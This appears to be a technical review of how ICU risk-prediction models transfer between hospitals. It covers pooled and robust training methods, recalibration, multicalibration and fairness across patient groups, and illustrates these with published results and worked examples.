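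The preprint, *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023), gives the results for each combination of databases, though some figures differ slightly from those in the final version. The table shows AUROCs for predicting death.

| Test database | Trained there | Best other database | Worst other database | Three others pooled | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
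| Amsterdam | 0.839 | 0.825 (eICU) | 0.753 (Bern) | 0.827 | 0.842 |
| Bern | 0.859 | 0.808 (MIMIC-IV) | 0.746 (Amsterdam) | 0.785 | 0.864 |
| eICU | 0.856 | 0.821 (MIMIC-IV) | 0.730 (Bern) | 0.828 | 0.850 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.869 | 0.848 (eICU) | 0.756 (Bern) | 0.839 | 0.869 |

Pooling mainly protects against choosing a training database that suits the new hospital poorly. A model trained only on the Bern data reached 0.730 in eICU, while one trained on three pooled databases reached 0.828. Nobody can know beforehand which single database will suit a new hospital best, so it is useful that pooling matches the best one.

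For kidney injury, the pooled network did worse than the best single-database network at all four test databases, by 0.013 to 0.038. It may have learned a mixture of somewhat different outcomes, because recorded rates of kidney injury ranged from 18.6 percent in Amsterdam to 41.7 percent in MIMIC-IV, and the databases store urine output differently. For sepsis, the pooled network did better at all four databases, by 0.014 to 0.024, but with another type of network this advantage disappeared at two of them.

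Adding the target hospital's own patients to the training data raised the AUROC substantially in Bern, from 0.785 to 0.864 for death and from 0.683 to 0.815 for kidney injury. Rockenschaub and colleagues concluded that good performance at a new hospital still depended on having compatible hospitals in the training data.

The pooled networks also often overestimated risk, perhaps partly because death rates differed between databases. In the mortality task, 8.7 percent of stays in the other three databases ended in death, compared with 5.5 percent in eICU. A hospital that imports a pooled model should therefore expect to recalibrate it.

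Pooling helps least when the outcome is a local decision. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models had performed very well on separate data from many institutions but did much worse at a single new site. Models built with the same method on that site's own data performed well there, probably because transfer to intensive care depends on free beds, nursing capacity and local protocols as well as the child's condition.

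*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared how well different types of model carried over between a European university hospital and MIMIC-IV. Logistic regression and other simple models carried over more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks, which often fitted local patterns. Because the comparison covered only two hospitals, it can't show whether complex models would carry over as reliably if trained on data from many hospitals.

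### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-served group:

choose the model with the lowest value of max(L_1, L_2, …, L_G),

where L_g is the average loss in group g and G is the number of groups. The training program gives each group a weight q_g. At each step it multiplies the weight by e^(η × L_g), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then trains the model on the weighted sum of the losses.

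Suppose the loss is 0.21 at hospital A and 0.31 at hospital B, the weights start equal, and η is 0.01. One step hardly changes the weights, but after 1,000 steps at the same losses, B has 73 percent of the weight. In practice the model improves at B as B's weight grows, so the losses move closer together and the weights change more slowly.

The groups can be hospitals or patient groups, and the choice can lead to different models. In the next example, the two hospitals are the same size, and 90 percent of the patients at each belong to group 1. The losses are invented.

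| Training method | All patients | Hospital A | Hospital B | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled training | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Group DRO over hospitals | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Group DRO over patient groups | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Each model is the best of the three by the standard used to train it. Group DRO over hospitals gives the two hospitals equal loss but raises the loss for group 2 from 0.35 to 0.45. Group 2 makes up only a tenth of the patients at each hospital, so its losses barely affect the hospital averages. Group DRO over patient groups gives the two patient groups equal loss but leaves hospital B with a slightly higher loss than ordinary training does. A developer could also treat each combination of hospital and patient group as a separate group, but many combinations would have only a few deaths.

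A model can have a high loss on a group without serving it badly. If a model gave every patient a predicted risk equal to the database's death rate, its log loss would be 0.44 in Amsterdam, where 15.8 percent die, and 0.21 in eICU, where 5.5 percent die. Group DRO would therefore tend to concentrate on Amsterdam even if the model could improve more in eICU. The same happens with age groups, because older patients die more often and their outcomes are harder to predict. Comparing the model's loss with that of a local model, or of one trained for each patient group, can show how much of a high loss is avoidable.

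Group DRO can also fail because it works with training losses. A large neural network may fit the training patients in every group almost perfectly, so that group DRO has no worst group to correct, but still predict poorly for new patients in one of those groups. Developers therefore need to limit overfitting and check each group's loss on patients not used for training.

### Five methods tested against ordinary training

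In their experiments on the four databases, Rockenschaub and colleagues used group DRO with databases as the groups. They also tested four other methods:

- **CORAL** penalises differences between databases in the network's internal features.
- **VREx** penalises differences in loss, by adding λ × variance(L_1, L_2, …) to the average loss. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger.
- **Fishr** penalises differences in how the training patients from each database pull on the network's weights.
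- **MLDG** uses some of the training databases as practice test sets, and favours changes that improve predictions there as well.

None of the five consistently did better than ordinary training. The AUROCs for kidney injury, measured on a database not used for training, show how much their results varied.

| Test database | Ordinary training | VREx | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.856 | 0.802 | 0.856 |
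| Bern | 0.683 | 0.754 | 0.686 |
| eICU | 0.804 | 0.656 | 0.815 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.835 | 0.746 | 0.833 |

VREx produced the study's largest improvement over ordinary training, in Bern, but reduced performance at the other three sites. Fishr often did much worse than ordinary training. For sepsis in Amsterdam, its AUROC was 0.562, compared with 0.742 for ordinary training.

Group DRO was the only method never significantly worse than ordinary training, and was significantly better in 2 of 12 experiments. The researchers counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.1, so about one of the 12 comparisons would look significant even if the methods were equally good. In one of the better results, the AUROC for death in MIMIC-IV rose from 0.833 to 0.848.

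Each network learned from only three databases, which may be too few to show which relations are stable. Adding more hospitals to the training data could make the special methods work better, but it also helps ordinary training. Rockenschaub and colleagues note that an earlier study of such methods in eICU found little to correct, because ordinary models already carried over well between US regions. They suggest that the training data included so many hospitals that almost every test hospital resembled at least one training hospital.

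These experiments measured only the AUROC, so the results would not show whether a method improved calibration or reduced missed deaths in one patient group. The Bern and Amsterdam data also do not include patients' race, so half of the test databases could not be used to check for racial gaps.

### Anchor regression

Londschien and colleagues had more success with a method that penalises a model for predicting too high or too low on average at individual hospitals. They used data on 400,000 patients from nine databases. They used six for both training and testing: eICU, MIMIC-IV, the older part of MIMIC-III, Bern, Amsterdam and Salzburg. To test on one of these, they trained the model on the other five. The Chicago, Zhejiang and Zigong databases differed most from the rest in their patients or available measurements, so they were used only for testing in the main experiments.

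The method, anchor regression, minimises

Σ over hospitals of [sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × n_h × (mean error)²].

The study uses databases in place of hospitals in this formula. With γ = 1, the penalty disappears and the method is ordinary regression. A larger γ increases the penalty for a nonzero mean error at any hospital.

Suppose hospitals A and B each have 100 patients, and a developer compares two models that predict creatinine. Model 1 relies partly on a treatment habit that differs between the hospitals, so its predictions are on average 0.10 too high at A and 0.10 too low at B. Model 2 relies much less on this habit.

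| | Sum of squared errors | Mean error at A | Mean error at B | Total with γ = 1 | Total with γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 20 | 26 |
| Model 2 | 21 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 21 | 21.24 |

Ordinary regression selects model 1, which fits the two training hospitals slightly better. With γ = 4, the penalty for model 1 is 3 × (100 × 0.10² + 100 × 0.10²) = 6, so anchor regression selects model 2. If the treatment habit differs even more at a third hospital, model 2 will probably do better there.

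For linear models, the method has a theoretical guarantee against shifts that resemble the differences between the training hospitals but are larger, and γ sets how much larger. Londschien and colleagues also built a version with boosted decision trees, which has no such guarantee.

#### How much it helped

The main test was to predict the logarithm of a patient's creatinine 24 hours ahead. With boosted trees, the penalty could reduce the mean squared error by around 1 percent in eICU, Bern, MIMIC-III and Chicago, and by around 3 percent at the children's hospital in Zhejiang. With linear models, the gains were 1 to 3 percent in Salzburg, Zigong and Zhejiang. For predicting severe kidney injury, the area under the precision-recall curve improved by about 1 percent at some databases and 4 percent in Zhejiang.

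Because a 1 percent gain sounds trivial, Londschien and colleagues converted the results into the number of local patients a hospital would need to train a model as good as the outside one. The penalty roughly doubled that number for several target datasets, including eICU with linear models and MIMIC-III with boosted trees.

These gains require a well-chosen γ, and choosing it is difficult. The right value depends on how much the new hospital differs from the training hospitals, relative to how much the training hospitals differ from one another. A developer can't measure this without data from the new hospital. Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time and chose the γ that worked best on average. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the six main databases but too small for the three most different ones.

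Choosing the γ with the best worst-case result doesn't solve the problem, because some databases have larger errors with any model, as in the Amsterdam example for group DRO. The best γ for linear models also depended on the usual penalty on large coefficients, and became about ten times smaller when that penalty was ten times stronger.

Anchor regression alone does not protect patient groups within a hospital. If a model's predictions are 0.10 too high for half of a hospital's patients and 0.10 too low for the other half, the mean error is zero and so is the penalty. A developer could extend the formula by calculating a mean error for each patient group at each hospital. Londschien and colleagues did something similar by combining the database with insurance type, ward, admission type and year. Linear models still improved for some targets, but the study compared errors between databases,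 not between insured and uninsured patients or between racial groups.

### When to use, refit or replace an outside model

Londschien and colleagues then gave the models increasing numbers of patients from the target database, starting with 25. The best strategy depended on how many were available:

| Local patients available | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Very few | Use the outside model unchanged |
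| More, up to about 10,000 to 50,000 | Refit the outside model with local patients |
| Above that | Train a new model on local patients only |

The upper boundary applies to five of the six main databases and varies by outcome. The lower boundary also varies, so a hospital needs to test whether refitting helps. For boosted trees, refitting meant keeping each tree's splits, such as whether creatinine is above a certain level, and updating the predictions at the ends of its branches. This requires data from fewer patients than training new trees.

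The point mentioned earlier, where a purely local model becomes as good as the unchanged outside model, falls within the middle range, at about 1,500 to 15,000 patients. If that point is 3,000 patients at a hospital with records of 5,000, a local model would beat the unchanged outside model, but a refitted outside model would probably beat both. A hospital that compared only the local and unchanged models would discard the outside model too early.

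The average eICU hospital has fewer than 1,000 stays, so many such hospitals would do best to refit an outside model or use one unchanged. Outside data help less when the target hospital is very different, as with the children's hospital in Zhejiang. Even among the six main databases, they helped less in Salzburg than elsewhere.

All of these boundaries describe average performance. A hospital with 20,000 patients may have enough to train its own model, but if 3 percent belong to a particular group, it has only 600 patients from that group. Data from other hospitals might still improve predictions for that group when they no longer improve average performance. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the strategies separately for each group.

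### Intensive care foundation models

A foundation model first learns general patterns from a large collection of records, often by predicting what will happen next, and developers then adapt it to many tasks. *PULSE-ICU* (Jang, 2025) fine-tuned one such model for 18 tasks, including predicting death. Developers hope that a model trained on records from enough hospitals will work at new ones without special training methods.

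The largest effort in intensive care is ICareFM, which Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2026) previewed in August 2025 and released in full in April 2026, both times under the title *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*. According to the preview's abstract, the training data contain more than a billion measurements from 650,000 stays in the US, Europe and China. The abstract reports that ICareFM consistently outperformed conventional models and recent foundation models in tests that included hospitals and tasks not used in training. It gives no results by patient group, so these findings are not evidence of smaller fairness gaps.

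Increasing only the size of the outside data brings diminishing returns. Londschien and colleagues report that Burger and colleagues found that quadrupling the outside data improves ICareFM's performance about as much as doubling the local data. If a hospital has 1,000 patients and the outside collection has 100,000, then 1,000 more local patients would help about as much as 300,000 more from elsewhere. Without local training, ICareFM did as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients, which is similar to the figures for anchor regression.

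*Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) also finds that outside data help most where local data are scarce. It pretrained a model on several pooled databases and fine-tuned it on a different one to predict death. This model did better than models trained only for that task, particularly with fewer than 5,000 training examples.

Some ICU foundation models have not been tested at another hospital. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 127,332 patients from a Massachusetts health system. For each test patient, the model generates 50 possible continuations of the record and uses the share in which an event occurs as the predicted risk. Its average AUROC over 19 outcomes was 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best of 144 models trained for specific tasks, though it did worse at predicting death. The researchers split patients from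 the same health system at random into training and test sets, so the results don't show whether the model carries over to other hospitals.

One of their experiments suggests why it might not. They added a treatment to a patient's record to see how the forecast would change. When the treatment was meant to correct a measurement, adding a drug with the opposite effect moved the forecast of that measurement in the same direction as adding the right one. We would expect this if the model treats a drug order as a sign of illness, so its forecasts could go wrong at a hospital with different prescribing habits. The model's inputs also include race and ethnicity, so it can learn relations specific to a group at the training hospitals that may not hold elsewhere.

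### Federated training

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their records. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the model's weights to a central server. The server averages the weights and sends the result back, and the hospitals repeat the process. This lets developers train on more data, but does not remove the differences between the hospitals.

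In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on 122,251 ICU hospitalisations from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston hospital behind MIMIC. They first converted all the records to the CLIF format. The models learned to predict the next event in a patient's record, and logistic regression then used the models' internal features to predict 12 outcomes. The table compares their average AUROCs with those of two conventional methods.

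| Model | Same health system | Another health system | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |
| Boosted trees | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 |

The event model lost about a third as much performance as the conventional ones, so the large losses in older studies may overstate the problem for newer models. However, the paper's description of its methods could mean that the logistic regression step was trained on patients from the target health system. If so, part of the event model's advantage came from local data.

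Pooling all the records in one place raised the model's average AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816. Federated training came close to central pooling, and most of its gain came in the first 5 to 10 rounds of averaging. It was most useful for hospitals with little data, because local models became competitive once they had about 3,000 training examples. Burkhart and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the difference between health systems, not the federated method.

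Federated training usually has the same objective as ordinary pooling, so each hospital influences the model in proportion to its number of patients. In this study, the University of Chicago had about 54 percent of the Black patients but only 18 percent of all patients, so a pattern specific to its patients or equipment would have limited influence on the shared model. The main comparisons average over outcomes and health systems, so they can't show whether Black patients gained or lost.

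### Better transfer and fairness

A training method that improves a model's average performance at new hospitals can widen a fairness gap. Suppose 900 patients in group 1 and 100 in group 2 die at a target hospital, and an ordinary pooled model misses 30 percent of the deaths in each group. Another training method lowers the miss rate to 26 percent in group 1 but raises it to 36 percent in group 2. The overall miss rate falls from 30 to 27 percent, because the model misses 36 fewer deaths in group 1 and only 6 more in group 2, but the gap between the groups grows from zero to 10 percentage points.

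Most of the research on transfer would not detect this, because its main results compare databases or health systems.

| Study | Main measure | Main results compare |
|---|---|---|
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | AUROC | Four databases |
| Londschien and colleagues | Squared error, area under the precision-recall curve | Nine databases |
| Burkhart and colleagues | AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve | Three health systems |
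| Lyu and colleagues | AUROC | Models within one health system |

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations*, compared ordinary training with group DRO and several variants for models that predict death in hospital, long stays and readmission. One set of experiments used intensive care data to predict death. With few exceptions, no method did better for the patient groups they examined than ordinary training on all the patients. They concluded that improving predictions for a group may require more data or less noise in the prediction problem. For example, replacing a faulty oximeter could help a group more than giving its patients extra weight in training.

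Even when such training helps a group at the training hospital, the gain might not carry over to other hospitals, as Yang and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

A developer who wants both better transfer to new hospitals and smaller performance gaps should start with a pooled model as the baseline. The developer can then train alternatives on the same hospitals, including group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) over patient groups, and compare each with the baseline group by group. Choosing a model and running the final test should use separate sets of hospitals. If the chosen alternative doesn't improve performance for the worst-served group in the final test, the pooled model is the better choice because it has fewer settings to get wrong.

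## Adjusting a model with local patients

Even a model trained on many hospitals often predicts risks that are too high or too low at a new one, so the hospital may need to adjust it using its own patients' outcomes. Small adjustments require data on only a few local deaths, but they correct only the size of the predicted risks. Larger adjustments can also change which patients the model ranks highest, but they need much more data. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats earlier advice to measure the model's local performance before adjusting it.

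### Six adjustments

| Adjustment | What the hospital estimates | What it can repair | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Nothing, or one number | Too many or too few flags | Predicted risks and ranking |
| Shift the intercept | One number | Risks too high or too low overall | Ranking |
| Correct intercept and slope | Two numbers | Also risks that are too extreme or not extreme enough | Ranking |
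| Fit a flexible curve | A series of steps | Errors that vary along the risk scale | Ranking, apart from ties |
| Refit the coefficients | One number per input | Ranking, if inputs have a different meaning locally | The choice of inputs |
| Train a new model | Everything | Also unsuitable inputs or outcome definitions | Faulty measurements |

To shift the intercept, the hospital adds the same number to every patient's log-odds:

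new log-odds = a + old log-odds.

*Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a stroke study, describes the procedure. A program fits a logistic regression in which only the intercept, a, can change, and this makes the predicted risks add up to the actual number of deaths.

An intercept shift moves every prediction in the same direction. Suppose 7 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 5 percent die, and 30 percent of those with a predicted risk of 40 percent. The low predictions need to rise and the high ones need to fall, which requires a slope as well:

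new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

Here a = −0.57 and b = 0.69 correct both predictions. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out that this correction leaves patients in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

Isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never falls as the predicted risk rises. Suppose a hospital sorts 400 patients into four bands of 100, from lowest to highest predicted risk, and the bands have 3, 7, 5 and 14 deaths. Deaths fall from the second band to the third, so the method merges those two and gives both a risk of 6 percent (12 of 200). In practice it starts with single patients instead of bands, which makes the ends of the curve unreliable. For example, if the patient with the highest predicted risk dies, the corrected risk at that end of the curve is 100 percent.

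None of these corrections can reverse the order in which the original model ranked two patients. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change the AUROC slightly, but it adds no information about who is sicker. If the model ranks the hospital's patients badly, the developer has to refit the model's coefficients or replace it. For example, refitting could reduce the weight of a lactate test at a hospital where the test is routine.

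### A shared correction and two groups

Suppose a model predicts an average risk of death of 12 percent and 8 percent of patients die. The approximate intercept shift is

ln(0.08 / 0.92) − ln(0.12 / 0.88) = −2.44 + 1.99 = −0.45.

The exact shift is slightly larger if predictions vary widely between patients. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20 percent, the log-odds fall from −1.39 to −1.84, which corresponds to a risk of about 14 percent.

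The hospital could flag the same patients without correcting the model by raising the threshold from 10 to 15 percent, because the correction turns an original risk of 15 percent into about 10 percent. But staff who read the predicted risks would still see figures that are too high.

Now suppose that group A makes up 80 percent of the patients, and that 7 percent of group A and 12 percent of group B die. The model predicts an average risk of death of 12 percent in each group.

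| | Deaths | Average prediction before | Average prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7% | 12% | 8% |
| Group B | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| All patients | 8% | 12% | 8% |

The correction makes the overall figure right and improves the predictions for group A, but group B's average predicted risk, which was accurate before, is now 4 percentage points too low. A group B patient whose predicted risk was correctly 14 percent now has a predicted risk of 9.4 percent, so the model no longer flags her at a threshold of 10 percent.

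### Heart surgery patients in Amsterdam

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) found errors of this kind in real data. The study covered 44,837 patients at three Dutch hospitals: Maasstad in Rotterdam, OLVG in Amsterdam, and Amsterdam UMC, an academic hospital. The outcome was death or return to the ICU within seven days of leaving it. The researchers trained boosted trees at each hospital and another model on pooled data from Maasstad and OLVG. They left the models uncalibrated to see how far off the predictions would be.

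At Amsterdam UMC, the pooled model predicted an average risk of 8.1 percent, but the actual rate was 5.9 percent. Nearly all of the excess came from heart surgery patients. The study did not test recalibration, so the last column approximates it by applying an intercept shift to the published averages.

| Amsterdam UMC patients | Actual rate | Pooled model | After an intercept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
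| Heart surgery | 2.2% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| Others | 9.2% | 9.3% | 6.8% |
| All | 5.9% | 8.1% | 5.9% |

Applying the same correction to all patients would still leave the heart surgery predictions at more than twice the actual rate, and would make the accurate predictions for everyone else worse. The researchers suggest that local practice explains the difference. OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive surgery, Maasstad performs no heart surgery, and hospitals discharge these patients from the ICU according to strict local protocols.

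At Amsterdam UMC, the pooled model had an AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.765 for the local model, a loss of 0.054. The loss was only 0.014 among heart surgery patients and 0.016 among the others, so most of it came from ranking heart surgery patients too high relative to everyone else. A separate intercept for each group would lower the predicted risks of heart surgery patients relative to the others, and would probably recover much of the lost AUROC without retraining. It would not improve the ranking within either group.

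### How far to go

Developers can use a closed testing procedure to decide how much to change a model. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction*, a Dutch study of heart valve patients, used one with four options: no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or new coefficients. The procedure selects new coefficients only if there is enough evidence that they differ from the old ones.

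Studies disagree about how often refitting is worthwhile. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, refitting and closed testing never did better than recalibration, and often needed much more data to do as well. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, closed testing selected refitting in both datasets, but the extra benefit was tiny. In one dataset, correcting the intercept and slope lowered the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.158, and refitting lowered it to 0.157. In the other, the correction lowered it from 0.286 to 0.267, and refitting lowered it to 0.266. With enough patients, a test can detect a difference in coefficients that hardly affects the predictions.

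*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, gives a sensible rule. If a model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are too high or too low, recalibration often works about as well as more complex changes. If the ranking is poor, the coefficients may need revision. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection* describes a model of infections after surgery that one hospital developed and two others updated. Updating improved the AUROC as well as the calibration, so it must have changed more than the intercept. The project had data on 23,903 infections, far more events than most ICUs could supply.

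The two simplest corrections adjust either the intercept alone or both the intercept and the slope, and adding the slope is often worth the small extra effort. At a New York health system, *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that correcting both generally worked better than correcting the intercept alone, and that it improved calibration across patient subgroups as well as overall.

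### Separate corrections for each group

In the example with groups A and B, the hospital could fit one intercept per group. Group A's log-odds would fall by 0.59 and group B's would stay the same. The difficulty is estimating these shifts. For n patients with a death rate of p, the standard error of an intercept shift is roughly

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)).

With 1,000 patients and 80 deaths, the standard error is 0.12, so the 95 percent interval for the shared shift of −0.45 runs from −0.68 to −0.22, and the model clearly overestimates risk. If the hospital has only 100 patients in group B, of whom 12 die, the standard error is 0.31 and the interval for that group's shift runs from −0.60 to +0.60. That interval includes both −0.45 and 0, so the hospital can't tell whether group B needs the shared correction or none. One compromise is to pull each group's shift towards the shared one, as a multilevel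 model does with hospitals.

*Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, a study of stroke patients in northern Israel, shows how uncertain separate corrections for each patient group can be. One model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, and 31 occurred; it predicted 15.6 among Arab patients, and 10 occurred. Correcting the model separately for each group would raise the predicted risks for Jewish patients and lower them for Arab patients. But the intervals for the observed-to-expected ratio, 0.86 to 1.73 for Jewish patients and 0.35 to 1.19 for Arab patients, both include 1.

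### Multicalibration

A model can be well calibrated overall and still make serious errors within groups. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* gives an example with 50 men and 50 women, in which the model predicts a risk of either 80 or 20 percent.

| | Outcomes at predicted risk of 80% | Outcomes at predicted risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 of 10 | 4 of 40 |
| Women | 36 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
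| All | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but at a threshold of 50 percent it flags men whose risk is 40 percent and fails to flag women whose risk is 60 percent. The hospital would do better to flag all women and no men.

Correcting each sex separately would solve this, but groups often overlap. An older Black woman belongs to at least three groups, each of which may need a different correction. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration for such cases. A model is multicalibrated if, for every group on a list and every band of predicted risk,

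|death rate − average predicted risk| ≤ α,

where α is the largest error the developer will accept. A program searches for a group and band that break the rule, shifts those patients' predictions, and searches again, because correcting the risks of Black patients may have upset those of women. It stops when no violation remains.

In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models that predict whether emergency patients will be admitted to hospital. They used 160,016 visits to the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data and 22,222 to a Boston children's hospital. At the first hospital, the average calibration error across combinations of race or ethnicity and gender was 8.3 percentage points without correction. Correcting for each characteristic separately reduced it to 7.4, and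 correcting for the combinations reduced it to 6.5. At the children's hospital, the figures were 11.1, 8.6 and 8.0. The AUROC hardly changed.

A substantial error remained, even though α was set at 1 percentage point. One reason may be that some groups were small. The program corrected any combination of group and risk band that contained at least 0.1 percent of the sample. If half of the visits were used for training, that minimum was about 80 visits at the first hospital and 11 at the second. With 80 visits and an admission rate of 30 percent, chance alone typically shifts the observed rate by 5 percentage points, so the program was partly correcting noise.

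Theory also implies that multicalibration needs many patients. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) explains that reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ patients when the list of groups is finite. That is 8,000 patients for an error of 0.05 and a million for 0.01. The formula leaves out constants, so only the trend is reliable, which is that halving the error takes about eight times as many patients. *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) studied models of heart disease and fractures. It used over a million patients for each model and no subgroup smaller than 5,000, according to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*. A typical eICU hospital has far fewer than 5,000 patients in total.

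Multicalibration may also be unnecessary. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, 2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular data, images and text. On tabular data, the algorithms did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks, and isotonic regression, which has no settings to tune, sometimes did nearly as well as multicalibration. However, a model calibrated for the population it was trained on may lose that calibration elsewhere, so a hospital importing a model can't assume the same result.

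A less demanding version, multiaccuracy, requires the average prediction to be right for each group as a whole, but not for each risk band within it. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, corrected models this way and then tested them on different populations. The correction reduced the groups' mean calibration error in those populations by an average of 71.8 percent. This suggests that a developer with plenty of data could make part of the correction in advance, which could help hospitals with few outcomes of their own.

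### Whether to use race in the correction

Those who favour using race argue that a correction that omits it isn't neutral. If group B in the earlier example is a racial group, the shared correction underestimates its risk by 4 points, and the model then misses more deaths in that group. British heart disease scores provide a precedent for including ethnicity. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* reports that older scores, developed largely in populations that did not reflect Britain's ethnic diversity, were unevenly calibrated across White European, South Asian and Black British patients. The newer QRISK3 and QR4 include ethnicity and deprivation, and their developers checked calibration by subgroup.

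One argument against correcting a model by race is that hospital records list the wrong race for many patients. Patients with no recorded race die more often, and they would have no correction of their own. Race is also a proxy for other conditions, such as less frequent monitoring, so a racial correction applies the average effect of these conditions to everyone in the group, including patients they never affected. The correction may also make a difference in care look like a fixed trait of the patients, and so reduce the pressure to remove it.

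The effect of correcting a model by race depends on how the hospital uses the prediction. Because APACHE IVa overestimated deaths in eICU most for Black patients, the correction would lower their predicted risks most. This could protect them when ventilators are rationed, but in a warning system they would get fewer alerts, which is harmful if the lower death rate doesn't hold for every Black patient.

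A hospital should therefore first correct the causes it can measure, then check whether a gap between racial groups remains. If one does, and the data include enough deaths to estimate it reliably, adjusting predictions by race is easier to justify when it brings more attention to patients whose risk was underestimated than when it takes treatment away. Whether or not the hospital makes this adjustment, the evaluator needs race data to check the result.

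### Separate thresholds

A hospital can also leave the predicted risks unchanged and use a different threshold for each group. In the earlier example of 200 patients in group B, the model missed 8 of 20 deaths and flagged 27 of 180 survivors at a threshold of 10 percent. Suppose lowering the threshold to 6 percent reduced the missed deaths to 5 and raised the false alarms to 50. The false negative rate would fall from 40 to 25 percent, the same as in group A, but the false positive rate would rise from 15 to 28 percent, above group A's 20 percent.

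Whether this is a good trade-off depends on why the model missed the deaths. Of the 26 extra patients flagged, 3 (11.5 percent) die, although the model gave them risks of 6 to 10 percent. The model underestimated their risk, so recalibrating it for group B would have been a more direct solution. If the predictions had been accurate, with an average of 8 percent, catching three more deaths would have required about 35 false alarms, or 11 to 12 per death, which is more than the nine that a 10 percent threshold implies. The hospital would then be accepting more false alarms per death in group B than in group A to equalize the false negative rates.

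Thresholds are also harder to set when groups overlap. However, *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) proves that, for a variety of fairness requirements, the best rule still depends on only one number per group. A patient's threshold then reflects all the groups she belongs to.

Another option is to change how the model is trained. Lett and colleagues trained models to minimise both overall error and the highest false negative rate in any group. At the larger Boston hospital, the average false negative rate across combinations of race or ethnicity and gender fell from 14.2 to 12.5 percent, while the AUROC stayed at 0.85. At the children's hospital, the average rate fell only from 10.8 to 10.2 percent, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

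### Dresden and Boston

When recalibration is not enough, the hospital must choose between an outside model and one of its own. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) compared these options using 25,062 patients from a university hospital in Dresden and 94,458 records from MIMIC-IV. The researchers trained six kinds of model on 28 routine measurements to predict death in the ICU, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 72 hours.

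Boosted trees were the best local models for predicting death, with AUROCs of 0.897 in Dresden and 0.885 in Boston. When models were transferred in either direction, an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each measurement and adds up the results, performed best. The AUROC fell by 0.061 to 0.065 for logistic regression and by 0.102 to 0.115 for a neural network. Models predicting long stays, which depend more on hospital policy, were much harder to transfer. The AUROC of Boston models fell by 0.150 to 0.201 in Dresden, though that of Dresden models fell by only 0.008 to 0.089 in Boston.

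Some measurements were related to the risk of death in opposite directions at the two hospitals. For example, a low concentration of inhaled oxygen indicated a higher risk in Boston and a lower risk in Dresden, probably because Dresden recorded ordinary air as 21 percent for patients who were not on ventilators. Adjusting the model's intercept or slope cannot fix this, so the developer has to correct the variable, drop it or refit its coefficient.

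The researchers then asked how many Dresden patients they needed before a model trained only on those patients did better than one trained on the same patients plus 55,832 from Boston.

| Model | Local patients needed | Approximate deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 29 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,250 | 71 |
| Boosted trees | 4,250 | 242 |

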